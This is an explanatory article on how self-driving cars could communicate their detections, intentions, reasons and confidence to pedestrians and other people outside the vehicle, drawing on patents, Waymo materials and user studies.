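# Explaining an automated vehicle's decisions to the people outside it

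## Who is outside the vehicle and what there is to explain

An automated vehicle is one that is currently driving itself. Some now work as taxis on ordinary city streets, where people who haven't booked a ride also encounter them. Suppose one slows as it approaches a woman standing at the kerb of a two-lane street with no traffic light. She has a few seconds to work out whether it is slowing for her and decide whether to cross or wait.

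If a human were driving, a pedestrian would look at the driver. *Pedestrian notifications* (Urmson, Mahon and colleagues, 2015), a patent for Google's self-driving cars, notes that drivers make eye contact, wave, speak or flash their lights to communicate with pedestrians. The inventors think that a car that stops without any such signal "may not be sufficiently reassuring".

Engineers and designers have since tried to fill the gap with lights, displays, projections and sounds on the outside of the car. Researchers call any such device an external human-machine interface (eHMI), or external interface for short. The usual aim is to show that the car has detected someone, or what it will do next. It is much less settled whether an external interface can, or should, also convey why the car acts as it does and how sure the system is.

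### From a person at the kerb to a car that brakes

In a safety report, Waymo (2020), which grew out of Google's self-driving project, described driving as answering four questions that human drivers also face: where am I, what's around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? Its cars locate themselves by comparing live sensor data with detailed maps made in advance. Four stages then produce the behaviour the woman sees: detecting objects, predicting their movement, choosing a plan and controlling the vehicle. The Google patent gives an example of each. Its numbers are only illustrative and its design is more than a decade old, but it shows clearly what each stage produces and so what there would be to explain.

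Detection starts from the laser, radar and camera data. The software groups neighbouring laser points into objects and estimates what each object is. In the patent's example, the software assigns an object about 5 feet tall and 14 inches wide a 99% probability of being a pedestrian, 0.5% of being a cyclist and 0.5% of being a vehicle. An interface could therefore show that the system has detected someone, where that person is, and how likely the classification is to be right.

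At the prediction stage, the software estimates whether that person is about to cross. The software in the patent uses her heading, her speed and her distance from the roadway or a crosswalk. It assumes she will go straight across the lanes if she has not yet stepped off the kerb, or continue on her present heading if she is already walking. Then it checks whether her path and the car's will meet. Waymo now describes the software in its own cars as predicting many possible paths for each road user, rather than just one. An explanation at this stage could tell her what the software predicts. A woman who is only waiting for a friend might be glad to learn that the car is slowing because the software wrongly predicts that she will cross.

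Most of the reasons are in the planning. The patent's procedure starts with the mildest option and checks whether slowing down would be enough, for example by leaving her at least 30 seconds to cross without the car coming within 20 feet of her. If not, it checks whether the car can stop completely short of her path without braking so hard that it skids or frightens someone. If neither is possible and the law does not require a stop, the car carries on. Slowing or stopping to let another road user go first is called yielding. A full account of the choice would mention distances, brakes, traffic law and the person in the way.

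Control turns the plan into braking, acceleration and steering. It is the only stage whose results she can see directly. People infer a lot from a vehicle's speed, braking and position, and researchers call this implicit communication.

The four stages are a simplification of how cars on the road in 2026 work, though something recognisable as each of them survives in Waymo's design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large trained model whose parts pass each other embeddings, long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. The model also produces explicit objects, predictions and planned paths, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. A pure "end-to-end" system goes further and turns camera pixels directly into steering commands. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says it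 is hard to understand how such a system reaches a decision. Waymo is defending its own design against rivals that, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems.

The difference affects where a display on the outside of a car can get its reasons. A staged system holds a record such as "pedestrian, about to cross, yield", which the display can use. An end-to-end system may have no such record, in which case a second model has to supply the reason. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system in which one network learns to drive from images and another writes a sentence about what the first is doing. They worry that the sentence may not reflect why the car actually acted as it did, because most of the available datasets contain video of the road and nothing about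 the car's internal state. A pedestrian reading the sentence would have no way to tell whether it gave the real reason.

Waymo's system may develop a milder version of the same difficulty. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides on the company's machine learning, lists "rationales" among the model's outputs, alongside driving actions and predictions. But Waymo says the vision-language models it uses for deliberate reasoning (models trained on images and text together) are too slow for real-time control. A rationale in words and the decision to brake can therefore come from different parts of the system, and somebody would have to check that they agree.

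### Four messages

An external interface could send the woman at the kerb four kinds of message, each answering a different question she might have.

| Message | Her question | What it conveys | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness message | Has it detected me? | The vehicle has detected someone | Detection |
| Intent message | What will it do? | The vehicle is about to stop, or to drive on | The chosen plan |
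| Reason message | Why is it doing that? | For whom or for what the vehicle is stopping | Whatever led to the plan: a person, a prediction, a traffic rule |
| Confidence message | How sure is it? | How certain the system is of what it detects or decides | Probabilities at any stage |

None of the answers can replace another. A car may have detected her and still plan to drive on. It may also be about to stop without having detected her, because a passenger wants to get out or someone else is crossing further along. An intent message would then be true, but she could still come to harm by acting on it. She might take the stop to be for her and step out, and the car would move off once its passenger had left. A reason message would prevent this mistake. If the car normally showed awareness messages, the absence of one might also make her hesitate. Experiments comparing awareness and intent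 messages have not settled which kind people need more.

Confidence differs from the other three because it qualifies them. A sign that the car is stopping looks the same whether the software estimates a 99% or a 60% chance that what it has detected is a pedestrian. People may therefore rely on the sign more than its reliability justifies, which researchers call overtrust. A percentage may not help a pedestrian who has two seconds to decide, but without some signal of confidence she cannot tell how confident the software is in its decision.

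Some cars also have a marker lamp, an exterior lamp that shows only that the automated driving system is switched on. She can't use it to answer any of her four questions, though she may learn from it that looking for a driver's eyes is pointless.

### What counts as an explanation, and for whom

Most external interfaces do not give explanations in the sense used in research on explainable AI. Omeiza and colleagues define an explanation as information that intelligibly gives "a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome or event, whether in text, speech or pictures. Read strictly, this definition covers only the reason message, because an awareness light reports a state and an intent sign announces an action. However, the same survey also uses the term more loosely, since its list of questions that an explanation may answer includes "what are you doing?", which it marks as non-causal, as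 well as the causal questions "why", "why not" and "what if".

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, write the explanatory information *I*ₑ as a set of four elements:

*I*ₑ = (*s*, *a*, *f*, *t*)

Here *s* is the traffic scene, *a* the action the car has chosen, *f* the factor that caused the choice (such as a red light or people crossing) and *t* the time at which the explanation arrives. An intent message supplies *a*, and a reason message supplies *f*. An awareness message supplies one part of *s*, the woman's presence in the scene as the car represents it. A confidence message matches no term in the formula. The time *t* is decisive at the kerb, because a reason that arrives after she has stepped into the road is of no use to her crossing.

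An example from the same authors makes it hard to draw a strict line between explaining and signalling. A Waymo car has stopped for people on a crossing, and its roof display shows one signal to the front and another to the rear. The pedestrians can take theirs to mean that the car is yielding to them. A driver stuck behind, who may not be able to see the crossing, can take the rear signal to mean that the car has stopped because people are crossing. The underlying fact is the same, but it serves as an intent message for the pedestrians and a reason for the driver. Whether a signal explains anything therefore seems to depend on what its recipient can already see.

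What there is to explain also depends on what the recipient expected. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) starts from the question "Why did you do *that* instead of *this*?" The driver behind expected the car to keep going, so for him "this" is driving on. For the woman at the kerb, it could be stopping sooner, not stopping, or moving off by now. A car passing a stranger has no chance to ask which alternative she had in mind, as a person could ask a colleague, so its designers have to guess in advance which contrast will matter to her.

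Researchers use "recipient" to mean anyone who has to engage with an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues sort recipients into three classes: end users; the developers and technicians who build and repair the vehicle; and regulators, auditors, accident investigators and insurers. End users include passengers, pedestrians (including those with reduced mobility) and other road users such as cyclists and drivers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) divides recipients similarly and adds car company executives. Atakishiyev and colleagues expand the group outside the car to include traffic police, who may need to check that a vehicle is obeying the law, and emergency crews working around it.

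These people want different things. An engineer looking for a fault needs detail that would confuse most other people, and an investigator needs a record that lasts for weeks. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) separate technical explanations, which cover algorithms and sensor data, from user-centred ones, which use plain words or pictures. They also find it unclear how existing methods will meet the needs of drivers, passengers, pedestrians and cyclists. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most explanation methods still serve developers, so even passengers are a lower priority.

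Passengers and pedestrians are both non-experts, but grouping them together hides differences that matter for design. A pedestrian is a bystander, a person outside the vehicle who is affected by its decisions but has not chosen to use it. Colley and Rukzio (2022), in *Challenges of Explainability, Cooperation, and External Communication of Automated Vehicles*, stress that bystanders have no say in whether they deal with the car and that nobody has instructed them in how to do so. Yet their paper follows the field's custom of discussing explainability for the people inside and covering communication with the people outside under a separate heading. The engineering association IEEE takes a broader approach in its standard 7001-2021, which sets five levels of transparency for every category of stakeholder, from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems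 More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

Bystanders are also a mixed group. Pedestrians are the main case, partly because researchers have studied them most. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications, of which 424 concern pedestrians, 73 drivers and 51 cyclists. Only three deal with people such as construction workers and first responders, who may have to work close to a stopped car and cannot simply wait for it to leave.

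### The first external interfaces

The idea of an external interface is older than most of the research on it. Google filed *Pedestrian notifications* (2015) on 3 December 2013 as a continuation of a September 2012 application. The patent was granted and published on 10 February 2015, and its record lists Waymo as the current owner. (Tran and colleagues call it the first known patent of its kind but date its approval to 2025, which must be a slip.) Urmson and colleagues received a second patent under the same title in November 2015. Other companies also took up the idea. MIT Technology Review's *New Self-Driving Car Tells Pedestrians When It’s Safe to Cross the Street* reported that the startup Drive.ai was preparing to test cars with external displays in California. Carmakers showed concept vehicles that projected crosswalks onto the road or had headlamps like eyes.

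Tran and colleagues fairly sum up the Google patent as "detect, decide, notify". Once the software has chosen a plan, the car carries it out and signals it. One drawing shows a display with a walking figure and the words "safe to cross". Another shows a stop sign, meant to tell pedestrians that the car will *not* stop, though someone could easily read it the other way. The inventors also suggest a loudspeaker announcing "coming through", a robotic hand that gestures, and robotic eyes to show that the vehicle "sees" the pedestrian. In the terms set out above, the eyes give an awareness message and nearly everything else gives an intent message. "Safe to cross" goes beyond intent because it implies that the whole street is safe, including from a car in the next lane whose behaviour the first car does not control.

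The notification in the patent includes only the final plan, without the reasons for it or a level of confidence. The software has some of the information needed for both, since it calculates that 99% probability and takes into account whether the law requires a stop.

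## Why the passenger's screen does not serve pedestrians

Passengers in an automated vehicle may already know why it has stopped, while a pedestrian at the kerb has to guess. Fortune (2017) described the passenger screen in Waymo's self-driving minivan at the time. If the van stopped at an intersection because someone was about to cross, passengers would read "yielding to pedestrians" and might see the crosswalk light up on the screen. This message gave the reason for the stop to passengers, who had no decision to make.

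A passenger display, the screen inside the vehicle that shows detected objects and the planned path, serves a different purpose from anything a pedestrian needs, so turning it to face outward would not be enough. It also works less well for passengers than one might expect.

### What passengers see

In *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a Google Design interview from the first months of Waymo's paid taxi service, Waymo's design lead Ryan Powell explains how his team drew the street on the passenger's screen. A green line marks the car's path, other vehicles are flat blue rectangles, and buildings are dim. Pedestrians and cyclists get the most detail because riders liked to see their arms and legs moving in real time. The screen also shows wheelchairs and crutches. Passengers can read at the bottom why the car has stopped, or that it is waiting for pedestrians to clear before it turns. If the car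 brakes suddenly for something passengers cannot see, a sound draws their attention to the screen.

The passenger's screen is meant to reassure riders. Powell's team once drew nearby cars from laser points as well, but the laser reaches only the side facing the sensor, so the cars looked half finished. The designers worried that riders would doubt the technology and switched to rectangles. This was reasonable, since the half-drawn cars did not mean the system had detected them poorly. But a display that reassures people may not be the best one for helping them judge how far to trust the car.

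Waymo was still inviting riders to follow what the car "sees" and its route in slides with safety figures through June 2025, but it has since redesigned the screens for its newest taxi. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes three screens whose contents depend on which seats are occupied. A rider alone in the right rear seat gets full controls, while the other screens may show a simple trip status or a media player. A "Calm Mode" cuts the trip information to a minimum. It is unclear from the announcement how much of the traffic drawing remains. The voice assistant, Google's Gemini, has no access to real-time driving data, so it cannot consult the driving system if a passenger asks why the car has stopped.

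Tesla gives camera pictures a larger role. Basenor's *The Cybercab UI, Explained in 5 Key Details*, a post on a vendor's blog, says an early version of the screen in Tesla's driverless taxi always shows large views of the rear and both sides at the top. According to the news site Teslarati, Tesla's spring 2026 software update gave rear passengers in its ordinary cars an interactive map they can use while the car is moving, a feature previously offered only in its robotaxis. Tesla's drawings of pedestrians and cyclists used to slide across the display, but Teslarati has reported that they now have moving arms and legs.

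### What experiments with passengers found

A taxi passenger cannot use the information on the screen to drive better, so researchers judge such displays by how they affect passengers' trust and awareness of the traffic, and by how much effort they take to watch.

Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, tested a display of what the car detects. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of a camera image to a class, such as pedestrian or vehicle. They used it to colour in the people, vehicles and signs in a video of a drive through Ulm, Germany, as if the colours were on the windscreen. Forty-one people watched the video with and without the colours. They rated their awareness of the situation at an average of 21.02 with the colours and 16.61 without. Their trust was almost the same (3.32 with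 the colours and 3.31 without).

The results for trust were more promising in a first experiment with 32 people and a simulated drive, but there the colours fitted every object perfectly. On the real footage, the colours flickered where the software's recognition was uncertain, and one participant wrote that the display had revealed "how bad the recognition still works". People rated themselves as more aware, but the experiment did not test whether they noticed more.

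Showing more of the car's reasoning did not help. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues showed each of 216 people one of eight versions of the same drive. The versions covered every combination of three displays, including none. The first display coloured in detected objects. The second put a circle above each pedestrian, dark blue if the software predicted that the person would cross, light blue if it predicted they would not, and yellow if the prediction was uncertain. The third drew the car's planned path as a row of arrows.

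People who saw the predictions reported a higher mental workload (12.40 against 9.89 on a 20-point scale) and more clutter (4.16 against 2.53 out of 7). They also rated the car as worse at recognising pedestrians and were more likely to think they would have driven better themselves, although the driving was identical in every version. Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5. Almost no version scored significantly better than the plain video on any measure.

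The researchers take this as a sign of overtrust. They think people who see no display assume the car is more capable than it is, and that the display corrects this assumption. They may be right, but the study did not measure how much trust the car deserved, and the results would look much the same if the predictions were distracting and sometimes wrong.

Mistakes in an explanation can upset passengers even if they don't affect the driving. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put 39 people in a driving simulator for three rides of about four minutes each, with spoken explanations instead of a screen. On one ride the explanations were vague, calling a traffic light a "traffic sign" and a pedestrian a "road user", which hid any errors in what the car had recognised. On the other two rides they were specific and exposed the errors. One of 22 explanations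 was wrong on one of these rides and 12 of 24 on the other, where the voice might give a cyclist as the reason when a pedestrian was crossing.

When half of the explanations were wrong, average anxiety was 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.79 when nearly all were right, and the feeling of safety was 3.86, compared with 4.93. Vague explanations did about as well as specific, mostly correct ones, with averages of 2.81 for anxiety and 4.89 for safety. A company that mainly wants calm passengers could conclude that vague explanations are the safer choice. But "stopping for a road user" would be nearly useless to the woman at the kerb, who needs to know which road user.

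What would passengers ask if they could? Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, showed 17 people short videos of ordinary driving, near-crashes and crashes, and told them that the car was autonomous and would answer questions. They collected more than 300:

| What the questions were about | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust after an incident | 23.9% | "Was anyone hurt?" |
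| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | "How often can you detect road signs?" |
| Diagnosing what happened | 18.5% | "Did the rain affect your braking ability?" |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | "Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us?" |
| The car's situation and status | 15.5% | "Was the light green when you turned?" |

Each main question led to three or four follow-ups on average, while uneventful drives prompted few questions or none. In a second study, with 83 people, Molaei and colleagues found that those who could only ask questions understood the incidents hardly better (median quiz score 58.33) than those who got no explanation (56.74). When a written account was provided unprompted, the median was 65.07. People may not know what to ask, so even when a passenger has time to talk, someone has to decide in advance what to tell them.

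### What the passenger has and the pedestrian lacks

These experiments took a good deal for granted that holds inside a car and fails at the kerb.

The simplest reason is that pedestrians cannot easily see the screen. It is close to the passenger and faces the seat, so a pedestrian would have to read it through the glass of a moving car, usually from behind. From outside, she can see the car's speed and position, its ordinary lights, and perhaps a marker lamp or a roof display.

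Passengers also have minutes to look. The Ulm video in the 2021 experiment lasted 3 minutes and 37 seconds, and the simulator rides were slightly longer. Powell describes a "lean back experience" in which riders look up when something makes them curious. By contrast, a car braking steadily from 30 km/h stops in just under ten seconds if it starts braking 40 metres away, and in about five if it starts at 20 metres. The woman also has to watch the road, so she can spend only part of that time on a display, even if it is large enough to read at that distance. If predictions are hard work for people with nothing else to do, they are unlikely to suit someone deciding whether to step off the kerb.

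The drawing also shows the street from the car's position, so left on the screen is the passenger's left, and the planned path runs ahead of the passenger and the car. The woman is facing the car, so she would have to swap left and right and then find herself among the other figures. In the simulated drive, people found a tablet more demanding than colours laid directly over the street. Colley and colleagues attributed part of the tablet's poor results to the work of matching each drawn object to the real one, even though the viewers were sitting in the car. The woman does, however, know whether she intends to cross, which the software can only estimate.

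A passenger knows that the car's behaviour concerns him, because every stop delays him. A pedestrian often cannot tell whether a stop is meant for her, and has to work it out from where she is standing and who else is nearby. She may not realise that no human is driving, a possibility that researchers have studied with hidden drivers. "Yielding to pedestrians" fully explains a stop to someone in the back seat, but if three people are waiting at the kerb, none of them can tell from it whether the car is yielding to them.

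Familiarity is harder to judge. Waymo's drawing underlines cyclists in blue and pedestrians in white, and a regular rider can learn this code, although early riders mistook some of the markings for possible pull-over spots on the app's map for information about traffic. Companies also teach their customers. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's transport regulator, contains a safety plan with a long section on educating riders about the technology and what to expect from it. Tesla publishes its *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) for people who use its driverless taxi. Pedestrians are not given a guide. Waymo does hold public events, and people who walk past its taxis every day presumably learn how they behave, but a designer can only count on the next person at the kerb knowing the conventions of ordinary traffic.

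The vehicle is designed to complete the trip, which is broadly what the passenger wants too. A pedestrian and the vehicle both need to avoid a collision, but only one of them can go first. Trusting the vehicle too much has little immediate effect on the passenger, who is already inside, but it may lead a pedestrian to step in front of the vehicle.

The company's interests differ too. Design researchers Martin Tomitsch and Marius Hoggenmueller write in 360info that carmakers have historically concentrated on passenger safety, which helps to sell cars. They recall a Mercedes-Benz manager saying publicly that the company would put passengers before pedestrians. They also note that some people step in front of driverless cars to see what happens, which disrupts the service. A company may therefore have a reason to tell pedestrians less than it could, since people can hold up a car more easily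 if they know it will stop. The woman has to rely on traffic law, where it gives her priority, and on her own caution.

### Copying the picture to the outside

Still, showing the passenger's picture on the outside has some merit. The data already exist, and giving people inside and outside the same information might prevent some awkward moments. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, mention an analysis of public videos in which passengers had to apologise for what their car had done. They consider the joint design of inside and outside interfaces promising, though results so far are only preliminary.

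A full picture would also let the woman check whether the car had detected her, which a plain green light would not. If she could not see herself in the picture, she would know to wait.

A picture of everything the car has detected does not show a pedestrian what the software has decided about her. Even if she finds her own figure among six others and sees that the planned path stops short of the crosswalk, the car may be stopping for one of the other six. Adding the predictions would help only if she knew what a dark blue circle meant and had time to look for it.

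Leaving objects out of the picture would cause a different problem. Colley and colleagues coloured in every object relevant to driving because they assumed that people would otherwise think the car had missed some. On the street, a simplified picture might alarm someone the car had detected but not shown, while a complete one would be cluttered. The picture might also hide the car's failings, since the same researchers think a manufacturer is unlikely to give customers displays that expose its system's weaknesses. If pedestrians saw a picture tidied up to reassure passengers, they might trust the car more than they should.

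A public display might also expose other people, depending on what it shows. Outlines of people who can already see each other reveal little. A live camera view reveals more, and the researchers in Ulm anonymised faces and licence plates before they used their footage. Even a drawing might show strangers that someone out of their sight was using a wheelchair, or where the software expected that person to go next. Passengers may already see such details, but a display on the outside would reveal them to everyone on the street.

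The messages inside and outside the vehicle must reflect the same decision, but they can differ to give each reader the information they need. The passenger's screen can still show "Yielding to pedestrians" while a sign outside is worded for the person about to cross.

### One stop, two audiences

A field experiment by Izquierdo and colleagues at the University of Alcalá in Spain tested an inside and an outside interface on the same car during the same stops. The car drove itself towards a crosswalk at 30 km/h, with a backup driver on board. Thirty-two people took part in pairs, one as the passenger and the other as the pedestrian, and then swapped. On the first run the car did not stop, so that participants would not take later stops for granted. Four runs followed in random order. The car braked either gently from 40 metres away or hard from 20 metres, each with and without the interfaces,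 though the researchers call even the hard braking conservative.

The pedestrian saw a strip of lights in the front bumper that shone red while the car was cruising and turned green when it began to brake. At the same moment the passenger's screen switched to the view from the front camera, with a red box around the pedestrian, and a voice announced "pedestrian detected". After each run both people rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. This is how many of the 32 chose one of the top two points:

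| | Gentle braking, interfaces off | Gentle braking, interfaces on | Hard braking, interfaces off | Hard braking, interfaces on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians: confidence that the car would yield | 15 | 26 | 10 | 17 |
| Passengers: confidence in the car | 21 | 25 | 8 | 16 |

The light made pedestrians significantly more confident whether the car braked gently or hard. The screen did the same for passengers only when the car braked hard. After gentle braking, the rise from 21 to 25 was not significant.

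The researchers measured how far away the car was when each pedestrian stepped into its lane. When the car braked gently, the light led people to step out earlier. When it braked hard, the light made no significant difference, even though people said they felt more confident with it.

The screen helped passengers when the braking was abrupt, and the light changed pedestrians' behaviour when the braking was smooth. The passengers' result makes sense, because they hardly wonder why the car is braking unless it stops sharply, and then "pedestrian detected" gives them the reason. The pedestrian already knows she is there. She wants to know whether the car will stop in time, and she cannot tell that from a green light on a car that is still approaching fast.

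The researchers likewise conclude that the risk people perceived in the car's movement influenced them more than the light did. Timing may also have mattered. The strip turned green only when braking began, so in the hard-braking runs it stayed red until the car was 20 metres away, which gave people less time to act on the green signal.

The experiment does not show how pedestrians would respond to the passenger's picture, because the two interfaces had different content. It also gave pedestrians some of the advantages that passengers normally have. They had seen the colours and been told the meanings beforehand. Each was the only pedestrian, on a single-lane road with no other traffic, and so had no reason to wonder whom the car was stopping for.

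## Finding out whether people know they are dealing with an automated vehicle

Unlike the pedestrians at Alcalá, people on a public street may not know that a car is driving itself or that it is stopping for them. A designer's first step is therefore to list the people who will be near the vehicle and work out what each is likely to know.

Researchers who study robots in public call bystanders "incidentally co-present persons" (InCoPs) because they just happen to be where the robot is. *FIT Guidelines* (Høystad, 2026), a design booklet from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, has a checklist that starts with where the robot will operate and which InCoPs, such as commuters, children and tourists, it will meet there. *Trusting Autonomous Systems* (Hjemly and Alsos, 2021) calls bystanders "secondary users" and includes a kayaker who meets a self-driving ferry among them.

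Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) argue in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* that these people are "incidental" only from the designer's point of view. These people are shopping with friends or restocking a restaurant when a robot comes down their street. The researchers want designers to ask instead who lives and works there. That should produce a better list of people to consider, because a window cleaner who meets the same cars every morning probably knows more about them than a tourist. The list for the woman's street might also include a man reading his phone, a cyclist behind the car, and a blind man who cannot see whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

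### Four states of knowledge

These people may or may not have noticed the car, know that it is automated, or realise that its decision concerns them. Four combinations matter most for design:

| What the person knows | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Has not noticed the vehicle | A man steps off the kerb while reading his phone | A sound, and a car that is ready to brake |
| Has noticed it, but not that it is automated | A woman tries to catch the driver's eye through a reflecting windscreen | A marker lamp, a recognisable design or public information |
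| Knows it is automated, but not that its decision concerns them | Three people are waiting at the kerb when the car slows | A signal that shows whom it is for |
| Knows all of this | A woman sees that the car has stopped for her and wonders whether it will stay there | An explanation, if there is time for one |

A remedy that helps one of these people may not help another. The man with the phone will miss any display, however clear, until he looks up. A marker lamp would stop the woman from searching for a driver, but the three people at the kerb would learn nothing new from it.

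An explanation depends on people already having the knowledge in the last row. "Stopping for a cyclist" answers the question of why the car has stopped, and people ask that only if they have seen it stop and think the stop matters to them.

It is less obvious whether they must also know that the car is automated. A woman who thinks a human is driving could still read "stopping" on a display and cross safely. But she would probably think the message came from the driver, and might assume the driver had also seen her child running up behind her. A confidence message would make even less sense to her, since human drivers don't announce how sure they are that they have seen someone.

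### What people notice when the driver is hidden

To learn whether passers-by know that a vehicle is automated, researchers must observe people who have had no warning, because inviting them to a study of automated vehicles would tell them to expect one. In a hidden-driver study, the driver wears a costume shaped like a car seat and drives the apparently empty car past them.

Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues introduced the method at Stanford University in *Ghost Driver* (2016). Their driver looked out through a sheer black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. Cameras recorded 67 people who met the car at a car park exit or a traffic circle, and 30 of them gave interviews. The interviewers first asked people to describe what had happened, then whether they had noticed anything special about the car and how they thought it was moving. They asked only later whether people could tell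 that there was no driver. This order is worth copying in studies of what bystanders notice for themselves.

Of the 30 people, 24 had noticed that there was no driver, four were unsure and two had not noticed. Slightly more people, 26, thought that the car was driving itself. But this car was hard to overlook because it had sensors on the roof and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car", and the driver accelerated in a way meant to attract attention. If the car had been unmarked, more people would probably have thought that someone was at the wheel.

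Berge, de Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cyclists’ perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews*, tested a vehicle closer to an ordinary car. At Delft, 37 cyclists each rode past a grey Toyota Yaris four times, and on two of those rides the driver was disguised as a car seat. Only 30% mentioned the missing driver when interviewed afterwards. The researchers then told the cyclists that the car could drive itself and had them ride past it four more times, calling out whether they saw a driver. They were right 93% of the time.

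The large difference suggests that most of the cyclists could have seen the empty seat on the first rides but had no reason to look for it. Some may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning. The conditions were also easy, with the car moving at about 10 km/h in daylight next to a cycle path closed to everyone else. Eye tracking showed that the cyclists looked at the road in front of the car while it was far away and at the windscreen only when it was closer. In faster traffic, cyclists might find out too late for it to help.

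People who report that a car has no driver may also have simply failed to see one. Berge and colleagues describe a 2020 hidden-driver study by Hensch and colleagues, in which 79% of participants correctly reported that the car had no driver. When a driver was visible, only 52% recognised that someone was at the wheel, presumably because of glare on the windscreen. Some of the 79% may therefore have seen only a reflection and guessed right. Testing only the apparently empty car cannot distinguish people who observe accurately from people who never see drivers.

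Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, sent a Nissan Leaf with a hidden driver around a university campus in Nottingham, England. A second researcher sat in the back like a passenger. The car carried the research project's logos, but apart from the external interfaces under test, nothing had been added specifically to suggest that it was driverless. In a survey of 64 people who had met the car, 33 believed that it was driving itself, 20 were not sure and 11 did not believe it. The researchers report that over 80% answered "yes" or "not sure", but only about half were convinced, and all the respondents had just read a question suggesting that the car might be driving itself.

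Pedestrians can miss even a bright display. Of the 43 respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 had not realised before crossing that the car had a display, although one version showed an animated face on the bonnet. Only 10 said the display had influenced their decision. An explanation on the display would have come too late for those 25, however well worded.

An empty driver's seat seems to convince people that a car is automated. Li, Currano and colleagues (2020), in *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, ran a field study with 130 people in the Netherlands, compared it with earlier data from the United States and Mexico, and then showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. Noticing that there was no driver was the only significant predictor of believing that the car was automated. Fewer people believed this when they saw the car on video than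 when they saw it in the street. The sensors and stickers at Stanford may have worked mainly by making people look for the driver.

### What they did, and what they said afterwards

At Stanford, nearly everyone crossed in front of the car as usual. On the second day, the driver approached faster, braked later and briefly moved again after stopping, and two people walked around the car. Both had looked for a driver so they could sort out the confusion. They knew that something unusual was in charge, but could not tell what it had decided about them.

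Another pedestrian described waiting to see what the car would do, starting to cross, and stopping again when it moved. Others took photographs. One person who was annoyed when the car crept forward said that a human driver would have got "a really negative reaction", but that they were less annoyed because an autonomous car was an interesting idea. Knowing that a machine is driving can evidently change both how people cross and how they judge a mistake.

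People's reactions may depend on how familiar they are with automated cars. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, the hidden-driver team began in the San Francisco Bay Area and went abroad after finding that people there were used to such cars. In some places, people crossed much more slowly when they suspected that a car was automated. "We were trying to run away from it. It's creepy," said one person in the Netherlands. Li and colleagues found that Dutch pedestrians in groups looked at the hidden-driver car for longer than those on their own, whereas those on their own looked for longer at a normal car. Perhaps people in a group point out the seemingly empty driver's seat to each other, though the finding does not establish that.

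From the first day of a Swiss trial by the research institute Empa, many people looked for eye contact with someone in control of the car. Older people were more afraid than younger ones. swiss.tech's *How people on foot react to automated vehicles* also reports that many didn't know Switzerland had approved driverless technology. People who don't know that such cars are allowed on the road have little reason to suspect that they are looking at one.

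Delivery robots raise little of this doubt, since nobody could sit inside a knee-high box on six wheels. Pelikan and colleagues filmed about 12 hours of robots run by the company Starship on the streets of Milton Keynes and Northampton in England. A few people made an effort to interact with them. One pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing for a waiting robot, another grabbed a robot's antenna, and some children stood in the way to inspect one. Most people paid little attention. Two pedestrians walking side by side moved into single file to let a robot pass, and another lifted a bag and squeezed past a lamp post.

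These people had noticed the robot and made room for it, but the researchers did not interview them, so nobody knows what they thought it was doing. In one scene, a pedestrian walking behind a robot almost fell over it when it braked abruptly at some markings on the ground. There was no visible obstacle, so the pedestrian had no way to foresee the stop. A brake light might have helped, but a marker lamp would not have, because the pedestrian could hardly have missed that it was a robot.

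### Marker lamps and other ways to tell people

Marker lamps are the most direct way to show people that a car is automated. The engineering association SAE International published a voluntary recommended practice for them, J3134, in 2019. Mercedes-Benz has won approval for turquoise marker lamps in California and Nevada. It developed them for a system that drives on motorways with someone in the driver's seat, so most people who see them there will be other drivers rather than pedestrians.

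Tran and colleagues found only one country, Singapore, that has enacted a rule on external signals specifically for automated vehicles. The rule dates from 2024 and covers trials. According to their summary table, it requires distinctive lighting in automated mode, but according to their text, it only allows the authorities to impose such requirements. China drafted a national standard for marker lamps in 2023, and Tran and colleagues still listed it as a draft in 2026. The standard is designated GB/T, which China uses for voluntary standards, so even a final version would not by itself oblige carmakers to fit the lamps. Most publicly documented automated vehicles in China appear to have no dedicated external interface.

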